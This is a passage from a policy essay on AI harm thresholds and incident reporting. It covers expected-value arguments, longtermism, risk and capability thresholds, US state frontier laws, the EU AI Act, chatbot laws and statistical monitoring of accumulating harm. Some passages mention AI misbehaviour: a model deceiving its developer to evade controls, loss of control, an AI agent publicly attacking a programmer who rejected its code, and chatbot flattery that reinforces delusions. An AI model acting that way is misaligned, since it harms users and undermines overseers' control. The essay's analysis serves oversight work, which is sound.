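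The method does not work for extinction. Extending the Dutch line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about one in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros) a year. No developer could prove that a system was that safe, and a regulator who applied the limit literally would have to ban any product that could conceivably cause extinction. Nobody drew the line for that purpose, and tolerability limits work much better for a chemical plant, or for a chatbot when researchers can count its users, than for a choice between A and B.

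### Future generations

The calculations so far count only people who are alive now. Longtermists argue that protecting the future is a moral priority because so many people could live in it, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greatest difference was between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants could live on for a very long time.

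About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at that rate, extinction would prevent about 130 trillion lives. B would then match A even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only one in 650 billion. If B lowered the chance by one in a billion, it would be worth about 130,000 lives instead of 8.

This argument assumes that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Jan Narveson rejected that idea in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), where he favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating more happy people. On his view, the 130 trillion lives don't count, but the deaths of 8 billion people are as bad as before. Longtermists often reply that most of us think it wrong to leave a poisoned planet to people born a century from now. Narveson could agree, because he claims only that nobody is wronged by never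 being born, and those people will exist and suffer.

The argument also assumes that humanity will last a long time if it survives the present danger. David Thorstad challenges this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every year from other causes, it can expect to survive only about another hundred years, with about 13 billion births. B then breaks even at one in 105 million, close to the figure without future generations. Longtermists who think extinction is likely must therefore also believe the danger is temporary.

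Counting future generations changes the ranking of A and B only when B lowers the chance of extinction by less than one in 40 million. If B lowers it by more than that, B prevents more expected deaths than A even among people alive today.

### Fanaticism and duties to particular people

With 130 trillion lives at stake, a project with a one in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction would be worth 1,300 expected lives. It would beat A even if the only evidence for that chance was its inventor's word. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this problem, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs any certain good. A government that reasoned this way would stop funding road safety and instead fund whoever claimed to protect the largest number of possible future lives.

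Policy could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small projects whose chances of success each fall below it might together remove a serious danger. Policy could also set a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth, but saving a billion more lives would then count for nothing once the ceiling was reached.

The objection is much weaker for a well-supported change in risk of one in a million, because regulators already act on probabilities that small. American aviation regulators limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. Their work can be checked because aircraft fly so many hours that small chances add up to crashes, but programmes to reduce extinction risk get no such check.

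A separate objection to adding up expected deaths is that a government might owe more to a particular person who will certainly die without its help than to 8 billion people who each face a one-in-a-million chance of death. But it may be impossible to identify in advance the people A would save. If the 200 deaths it prevents would have fallen at random among 200 million drivers, A lowers each driver's risk of death by one in a million. B lowers the risk by the same amount for 40 times as many people.

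The duty is strongest when the victims are already known and the government itself is hurting them. Arkansas owed disabled people the hours of care that its faulty program had cut. It owed them this even if the money could have helped others more, just as a debtor must repay a creditor even if a charity could do more good with the money.

### Preparing without knowing the odds

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues for preparing for rare events without appealing to the interests of future generations or relying on an exact probability. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) borrows a term that Nassim Taleb popularised for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Kolt argues that AI is likely to produce such events because new abilities often surprise the people who build the systems. Developers under pressure from competitors have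 little reason to prevent harms that fall on the rest of society, and lawmakers tend to overlook dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify.

Kolt therefore wants governments to use different kinds of safeguards, so that one failure doesn't cause the others to fail. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. They will fail together more often if, for example, both depend on the same company's tests. Kolt also proposes trying out rules before settling on them. In one of his examples, a government pays people to find flaws in risky AI systems, then plants flaws to see whether anyone catches them.

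Kolt rejects the precautionary principle, which he describes as putting safety ahead of everything else, because delaying a useful technology can also hurt people. When probabilities are unknown, he draws on the maximin rule, under which a government picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whose account of the rule Kolt follows, thinks it is usually a poor guide to policy but useful when probabilities are unknown.

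Strict maximin gives no reason to choose B over A, because B makes extinction less likely without ruling it out, so the worst outcome is the same under both. Kolt's more modest recommendation, to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, does favour B, but someone has to decide how much extra. If a government counted each death in an extinction as five, B would break even at one in 200 million instead of one in 40 million. Kolt's argument is more persuasive as a reason to keep several inexpensive safeguards than as a way to choose between two costly programmes.

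### Setting limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues adapt the methods of safety regulators to AI. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a model's developer must add safeguards. Testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risk, although risk is what society ultimately cares about.

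They therefore recommend starting with the risk. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the risk threshold. It then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high. Because the risk estimates are so poor, the risk threshold should inform the decision without settling it. A company that crosses the threshold might have to notify its regulator or commission more tests.

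Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and estimating each step towards a disaster separately, so that no assessor controls the final number. They think regulators should ideally set the limits, because the public would bear the harm.

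Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for all companies and ended up with a different kind for each danger. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimated $500 billion in yearly worldwide damage and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated how many more attacks a model would enable and how often those would succeed. They estimated that if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the extra damage would be $67.9 billion a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access.

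About 73% of the extra damage comes from phishing, email fraud, ordinary malware and ransomware against smaller firms. Each case causes far less damage than a catastrophe, but together they push the total above a figure taken from laws on catastrophic risk. This result is useful to people worried about intermediate harms, but it depends heavily on its inputs. The researchers chose the division among attack types and most of the success rates themselves, and they left out AI's help to defenders. For the most important type of corporate attack, two ways of estimating the success rate gave 60% and 8.4%.

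The proposed threshold for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar estimate. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate that testers can distinguish from zero. This wording is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but a single success in any number of runs meets the chosen statistical test, a Clopper–Pearson lower bound above zero. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both would have crossed the threshold.

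The researchers found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. For AI systems that speed up AI research, they dropped expected harm and proposed acting when progress runs at five times its earlier trend for at least three months. They calculated that progress up to Mythos Preview had been 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend. Expected harm is thus more useful for fraud and computer intrusion, where there are past cases to learn from, than for the dangers that people most fear.

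### Do the two aims compete?

Some measures reduce both intermediate harm and the risk of something far worse, so a government can fund them without settling the effect of B. Incident reporting is the clearest example. A report that a chatbot helped a criminal write malware can lead to a fix and improve estimates of the risk from larger attacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small harms for this reason, and Anterola and colleagues expect incident reports to improve their own estimates.

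| Measure | Effect on intermediate harm | Effect on the risk of far greater loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | finds faults in products already in use | supplies data for risk estimates |
| Independent testing of models | can find unsafe advice and weak safeguards | can find dangerous abilities before release |
| Restricted access to models that can hack | reduces fraud and ransomware | reduces attacks on critical infrastructure |
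| Driver monitoring in cars | prevents crashes | almost none |
| Appeals against automated benefit decisions | restores care or income | almost none |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | little | makes biological attacks harder |

Whether a measure helps against both catastrophes and lesser harms depends on its design. A reporting system that accepts only reports of catastrophes would give regulators no information about fraud, and a test of hacking skill can't detect bias in a loan program. A testing body can help with both only if it has the staff and authority to run both kinds of test.

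Measures that serve only one aim compete for money and skilled people. An engineer who spends the year on driver monitoring can't spend it on DNA screening, and the choice between them depends on the same unmeasurable probability as the choice between A and B. Measures that serve both aims are the better place to start, because an incident report is worth having whether that probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

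## Where do present laws draw the line, and what falls below it?

Three American states and the European Union (EU) require some AI companies to report serious harms to a government. The states mostly set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU sets it at one death. Other laws set no number and apply to particular products, such as cars or companion chatbots. Whether a law covers a harm therefore depends on the type of system that caused it as well as how many people it hurt.

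### The American laws on frontier models

The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", including mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He then ordered an expert report, which called for more transparency and whistleblower protection, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In its newsletter *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety describes SB 53 as an attempt to write the report's recommendations into law.

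SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk, described earlier, requires a minimum number of victims or dollars of damage from a single incident involving one of three kinds of behaviour by the model. The text in AGORA excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model made no material contribution. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as a loss of property.

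The single-incident condition can exclude large losses that are spread across many incidents. If a model working without human supervision stole $10 million from each of 200 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would be only 1% of the $1 billion threshold. However, the Act does not define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that the 200 thefts were a single incident.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. The Act doesn't prescribe what the tests must find, but it requires the company to follow its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from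 models it uses internally. It must not make materially false statements about any of this. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four types:

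- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this results in a death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

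California already sets the threshold at one injury for theft and loss of control. Its law doesn't define "loss of control", and it could matter a great deal whether the phrase covers a chatbot that ignores its safety training.

The reporting duty covers smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had little revenue would have to report a death, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

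New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and replaced most of it three months later. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on condition that lawmakers amend it. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common regulatory model is emerging among the states.

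| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 2028 |

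New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, and charges the large developers for running it. That office could ask for more information about incidents without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, prohibits the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and prohibits fees that depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

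The audits address one complaint about California's law, SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. An employee who found that a chatbot was making teenagers more depressed would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

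### One death under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists four outcomes that an AI system might "directly or indirectly" lead to: a person's death or serious harm to their health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require a single cause or a particular kind of behaviour by the system.

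Two groups of companies must report such incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, have at most 15 days to report, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

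The other group makes general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its duties began in August 2025. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess and reduce these risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

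A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that its model caused or is reasonably suspected of causing, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. Deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Companies that sign must then send updates every four weeks and look for incidents in press reports, research and public databases.

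The EU therefore sets a low threshold for what companies must report, but a high one for which companies must report. The maker of a companion app that runs on its own modest model may fall outside both groups required to report, even if the app contributes to several deaths.

### Laws for particular products and harms

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, regardless of how much computing went into them. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must tell the child at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human.

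From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. That figure is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more users, better detection or more people in despair. SB 243 does not require operators to report deaths, but people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The frontier laws don't allow such suits.

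China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address similar harms. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over a conversation when a user spoke of suicide, and a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Unlike a threshold based on computing power, one based on users measures how many people a chatbot could affect.

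From 2 December 2026, EU law bars anyone from selling or operating AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban covers tools built for this purpose, and also systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider has not taken adequate precautions. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

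Grok's maker did not advertise it as a tool for making abuse material, so a ban on purpose-built tools might not have covered it. The second part of the ban fits the episode much better, because users could easily reproduce such images and X's later limits quickly reduced their number. A court would still have to decide which precautions were adequate.

Older American laws also apply to harms that kill few people or none. Medical device makers must generally report a death to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days if their product may have caused or contributed to it. The road-safety regulator NHTSA can require a recall of cars with dangerous defects, including software defects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children.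 But companies have no general duty to report deaths to the FTC, so it depends heavily on complaints and its own inquiries.

### Four events under these laws

The table applies the laws to four hypothetical events and assumes that every duty described so far has taken effect. In the last event, 5,000 people die after separate conversations in which a popular general-purpose chatbot gave dangerous advice.

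| Event | State frontier laws | EU AI Act | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suicide after chatbot use | no report, unless the death counts as the result of theft or loss of control | report if the chatbot runs on a systemic-risk model and may have contributed | SB 243 requires safeguards in companion chatbots, but no report of the death |
| 40 deaths from one faulty medical model | none | deaths from a medical device go through device law | report to the FDA or a European device regulator, if the software is legally a device |
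| A cyberattack causing $900 million in damage | probably no report, though the framework must cover attacks of this kind | report if a systemic-risk model caused or enabled it | a listed American victim must tell investors if the loss is material |
| 5,000 deaths spread over a year | none | report each death that the provider links to its systemic-risk model | consumer law, with no general duty to report |

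Whether the suicide must be reported depends heavily on the kind of chatbot. The provider of a systemic-risk model would have to report it to the EU, but might never hear of the death if another company had built the app. To address this, the code of practice requires signatories to give such companies and their users a clear way to report incidents. In California, the same death would not have to be reported unless someone persuaded a court that a chatbot encouraging suicide is a model out of control.

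The threshold of 50 hardly matters for the medical model. The states count deaths and serious injuries together, so 11 more serious injuries would bring the total to 51. The event would still fall outside all three state laws because their list of behaviours doesn't include causing death through carelessness. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths would not change that.

Medical device law covers this case well. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits reports under the Act for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, according to a clause reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. This spares manufacturers from reporting the same death twice. But device law applies only if the software counts as a medical device, which depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. If a hospital used an ordinary chatbot for the same job, there might be no duty to report to a device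 regulator.

The cyberattack falls $100 million short of the states' damage threshold, though it would have exceeded SB 1047's $500 million threshold if it had hit critical infrastructure. Estimating the damage could take months, so a developer may not know within 72 hours or 15 days whether the event counts. The states' definition also covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that criminals directed throughout could cause $5 billion in damage and still fall outside it. The EU's phrase "serious harm to property" avoids both problems, but companies must guess what counts as serious.

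The 5,000 deaths are a hundred times the threshold in the state laws, but they trigger nothing under those laws because they are not a single incident and bad advice is not a listed behaviour. In the EU, each death could be a serious incident, but only if the provider notices it and suspects a link to its model, which is unlikely when the deaths look like ordinary ones. The EU duty to assess systemic risk could help, because it covers foreseeable harm to public health before anyone identifies a victim. But a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, since a weak chatbot can also give bad advice.

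### The case for a high line

According to SB 53's findings, the legislature kept the law narrow because it wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A small firm may have no staff who could write a risk framework, and a rule for every AI product would cover thousands of firms whose products could never help anyone make a weapon. With a high threshold, a regulator with a small budget also knows where to look first.

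Supporters can add that a high line in one law leaves other laws in force. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly add to those in other laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, while the RAISE Act deals with a different danger. On this view, the FDA should handle the medical model and NHTSA the car, because they understand those products, and a new AI office should handle what no existing agency was built for. This division of labour holds only as long as federal law doesn't displace the state rules.

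The older agencies regulate by type of product, and a general-purpose chatbot does not fit any one type. The same chatbot can act as a tutor, a therapist and a doctor without becoming a medical device. Some decisions also have no safety regulator. No American agency, for example, was responsible for approving Arkansas's home-care program or collecting reports about its errors.

Lawmakers have tried to fill part of this gap. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, that would put frontier developers and large chatbot providers under one scheme for reporting safety incidents. The same office could then see both a weapons risk and a pattern of self-harm, though the two call for different expertise.

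### What makes a good threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that followed Newsom's veto, considers thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities or its impact on the world. SB 53 adopts several of the report's tests for choosing a threshold and requires California's Department of Technology to apply them when it recommends changes each year. Under these tests, companies should be able to tell early, preferably before training begins, whether a law covers them. The answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it.

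| Threshold | Can a developer know early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | yes | fairly | only roughly, without the developer's records |
| Yearly revenue | yes | yes | easily for listed companies |
| A model's abilities | only after testing | no | yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | only after release | fairly | with usage records |
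| Deaths or damage | only after the event | often not | depends on the evidence of cause |

The ratings are rough, but they explain why the states use computing power and revenue to decide which companies to regulate. Neither measure tracks harm closely. Computing power is a poor predictor of how many lonely people will use a chatbot, and SB 53's own findings state that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. A threshold based on the number of users would fit everyday harms better, and a company that crossed it could have a few months to comply.

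The case for a high threshold is much stronger when deciding which companies to cover than when deciding which harms they must report. If California lowered its death threshold from more than 50 to one, the law wouldn't cover any more companies. Those it already covers have revenue above $500 million or have trained a model at enormous expense, so they could afford the extra reporting.

A lower line would still have drawbacks. A company with hundreds of millions of users might face thousands of deaths in which its chatbot may have played a part, and a cautious legal department could report them all. The state would then have to find the few reports that mattered. This is a reason to ask for brief reports and require evidence of a link, as the EU does, and to reserve more expensive duties, such as risk frameworks and outside audits, for larger dangers.

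California's yearly review is unlikely to prompt this change. SB 53 requires the department to reconsider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", including their computing and revenue thresholds, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition's 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and its single-incident requirement will stay as they are unless the legislature changes them.

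## Why do reporting rules miss harm that accumulates, and what would catch it?

California's rule applies only to a single large incident, so it will miss a harm that grows by a few cases a day. Other reporting rules for AI have a similar weakness, because they require a company to notice an event, judge how bad it was and report it by a deadline. Months of conversations with a chatbot can hurt someone without any event for the company to notice. Financial regulators already deal with losses that accumulate, and two of their methods could work for AI: counting related incidents together and watching for an abnormal change in a rate.

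### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, drew up a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. They began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and ended with eight criteria. An assessor works through them in order:

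1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Do the rules cover this kind of system?
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's loss of control over a system.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor considers their harm together.
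5. Has the harm reached "severe" or "catastrophic" on a five-level scale from MIT?
6. Is the harm spreading across borders, so that containing it takes international action?
7. Is some of the harm irreversible, with consequences for other countries?
8. Was there a near miss that could have been severe, caused by a fault that other systems may share?

A yes to question 3, 5 or 7 leads to escalation, which brings in other governments. A yes to question 6 usually does too. A yes to question 8 leads to an alert, which warns other countries without mobilising them. The assessor discards all other incidents, though a discarded incident can still be serious for one country.

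The researchers then applied the procedure to ten documented incidents. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | escalate | good evidence of AI's role |
| Grok's sexualised images | escalate | spread across borders, with investigations in 12 jurisdictions |
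| Psychological harm from chatbots | escalate | spread across borders, inferred from worldwide use |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | escalate | linked incidents in several countries |
| Websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data | escalate | spread across borders and very costly to reverse |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | alert | near miss involving 1.5 million access tokens |
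| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | alert | little confirmed harm, but a worrying failure |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | discard | no confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets | discard | military use |
| OpenAI's failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |

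The procedure worked best for events with a clear beginning and a documented role for AI. Grok's images and the psychological harm were harder to assess. The researchers report that neither reached "severe" in any category of harm on the severity test, although both scored one level below it in several. The scale does not combine categories or account for child victims. Both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders.

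Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers write that Grok's images did pass the severity test once they added the harm together. The discrepancy matters for national reporting rules, which have no reason to include a test for cross-border harm. A national regulator using the same scale would have caught the Grok episode only if the images passed the severity test.

Ten cases can't show how often reporting rules fail, especially since the researchers picked some to test edge cases. They also designed the procedure and answered its questions themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might answer differently. Some of their answers are open to dispute. Their framework excludes no fields, yet they discarded the Israeli case because it was military. It also keeps an incident under provisional review when AI's role is unclear, yet they discarded the ricin plot.

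The researchers compared the wording of California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act with their own criteria. They did not observe a company deciding whether to report these incidents under either law. The comparison is therefore good evidence of gaps in the wording, but weaker evidence of what companies and regulators will do.

### Four ways to miss a harm

A shorter version of the study, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describes four features of current rules that could leave serious harm unreported.

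One reason reporting rules miss harm is that they wait for it to be confirmed. A company may see thieves copy a model's weights but never learn what they did with the copy. SB 53 makes the theft reportable only if it results in death or injury, which the company may learn about only after others do. Gomez and colleagues would require companies to report such thefts immediately. Public health has a precedent, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild.

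The Canadian shooting shows the same problem. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account for violent activity but decided that the danger did not meet its threshold for telling the police. The researchers use the case to argue for earlier escalation, but their own procedure discards it because none of their three emergencies covers a user who seems likely to attack someone.

Rules can also miss harm by treating incidents one at a time, as SB 53's single-incident condition does. A single sexualised image ranks low on a severity scale, but millions of them on a large social network do much more damage.

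Another obstacle is that some legal terms can't be tested quickly. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply that during an emergency, a company's staff would need to know every such obligation, what counts as breaking it and how a breach would appear in their data. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance. Any substitute will leave out some breaches, so it should supplement the legal definition rather than replace it.

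The last problem is that reporting rules treat continuing harm as an event. Psychological harm from chatbots can affect some users every week, in every country where people use the product. If its existence is enough to trigger escalation, officials will get constant alerts and learn nothing from them. But officials who get used to the harm and ignore it won't notice when it gets worse.

Harm that accumulates may already be getting worse. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anthropic checked 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, and between one in 70 and one in 50 were mild. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The analysis measured potential rather than confirmed harm, and there was no agreed limit for judging the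 increase.

### Counting related incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms report major computer failures. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), smaller failures count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. Gomez and colleagues describe the rule as if a shared cause or the six-month period were enough, but the regulation requires all three conditions.

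Suppose a software fault shuts down a large bank's payment service for an hour in March and again in June. Each failure locks out a different 60,000 customers and costs the bank €60,000. Two of DORA's thresholds are 100,000 affected customers and €100,000 in costs, and neither failure reaches either one. Together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000. That crosses both thresholds, which is enough to make a failure of a critical service reportable.

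Firms must look every month for patterns of repeated small failures, although the smallest firms are exempt. The European Commission explains that these failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages its risks. Its reporting template must also let firms report recurring incidents.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents by three kinds of shared cause:

- a technical cause, such as the same model or software component, within about 30 days;
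- a similar use or group of users, such as teenagers with companion chatbots, within about 60 days;
- the same behaviour in different models, such as flattery that reinforces delusions, within about 90 days.

In the earlier hypothetical, 5,000 people die over a year after one chatbot gives dangerous advice. That is about 14 deaths a day, so a 30-day window would contain about 410, and the total would pass California's threshold of 50 on the fourth day. California would also have to add dangerous advice to the behaviours its law covers, and somebody would have to connect each death to the chatbot.

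Deciding whether incidents share a cause is harder for AI than for a bank's software. Engineers can often trace a failed payment to a specific fault, but they may not know why a language model gave a particular answer. A definition of shared cause as broad as "bad advice" could keep a company with hundreds of millions of users permanently above the threshold, while requiring the same technical defect would leave most chatbot cases ungrouped.

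### Watching for a change in the rate

Grouping works only when someone can identify the individual cases. For a standing condition, Gomez and colleagues recommend tolerance-based monitoring, in which a company regularly measures a harm and raises an alarm when the rate exceeds an agreed limit. Financial firms monitor fraud this way. They always expect some losses, so they escalate when losses rise too far above a baseline.

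Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's users show a particular warning sign, which is OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania. Each week, the company checks a random sample of one million users. It should find about 700 cases, but chance will make the count vary. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of that variation, is

√(1,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.9993) ≈ 26

If the true rate rises by 10%, the expected count goes from 700 to 770. The extra 70 cases are about 2.6 standard deviations, so a company watching the figures would probably notice, though how soon would depend on its alarm threshold.

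| Alarm level | False alarms when the rate hasn't changed | Chance of catching a 10% rise in the first week | Chance of catching it within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 753 cases, 2 standard deviations above normal | about one a year | 73% | over 99% |
| 780 cases, 3 standard deviations above normal | about one in 14 years | 37% | 84% |

False alarms add up when a regulator watches many figures at once, even if one a year seems tolerable for a single figure. With 10 warning signs in each of 20 countries, and a sample of a million for each combination, the lower alarm level would produce about 237 false alarms a year and the higher level about 14.

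These figures also assume that the true rate stays constant when nothing is wrong, but it may change with school terms, the weather or the news. If such changes typically move the count by 5%, or 35 cases, the combined standard deviation rises to about 44. A 10% increase is then only 1.6 standard deviations, and a larger sample would not fix the problem. The company would need a long record to learn how much the rate normally varies.

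A company that compares each month's rate only with the previous month's may also miss a slow increase. If the rate grew by 2% a month, it would be 27% higher after a year, but each monthly rise might be too small to raise an alarm. The company should therefore also compare the current rate with a fixed starting point.

Even if the increase in the count is real, AI may not have caused it. An economic crisis could leave more people distressed, and some of them would talk to a chatbot about it. The company might also have attracted users who were already at higher risk. A staged release to randomly chosen accounts, as described earlier, could help show whether a new version of the model caused the increase.

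Changing the detection software can have the same effect on the count. If an update raised the share of real cases it found from 70% to 77%, the number of correctly detected cases would rise by 10% even if the users hadn't changed. Companies could check for this by running the old and new software on the same conversations for a few weeks.

False positives can also hide an increase. If half of the 700 flagged users were not ill, a 20% rise in real cases would add only 70 to the count and look like a 10% rise. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, but it isn't strong enough evidence to support a fine.

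Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* calls for agreement on baselines and on how large or fast a change should be before it triggers a response. If each company uses its current rate of harm as the baseline, the most harmful product gets the most generous limit. A regulator could avoid this by comparing similar products and requiring the worst to improve, even if their rates are steady.

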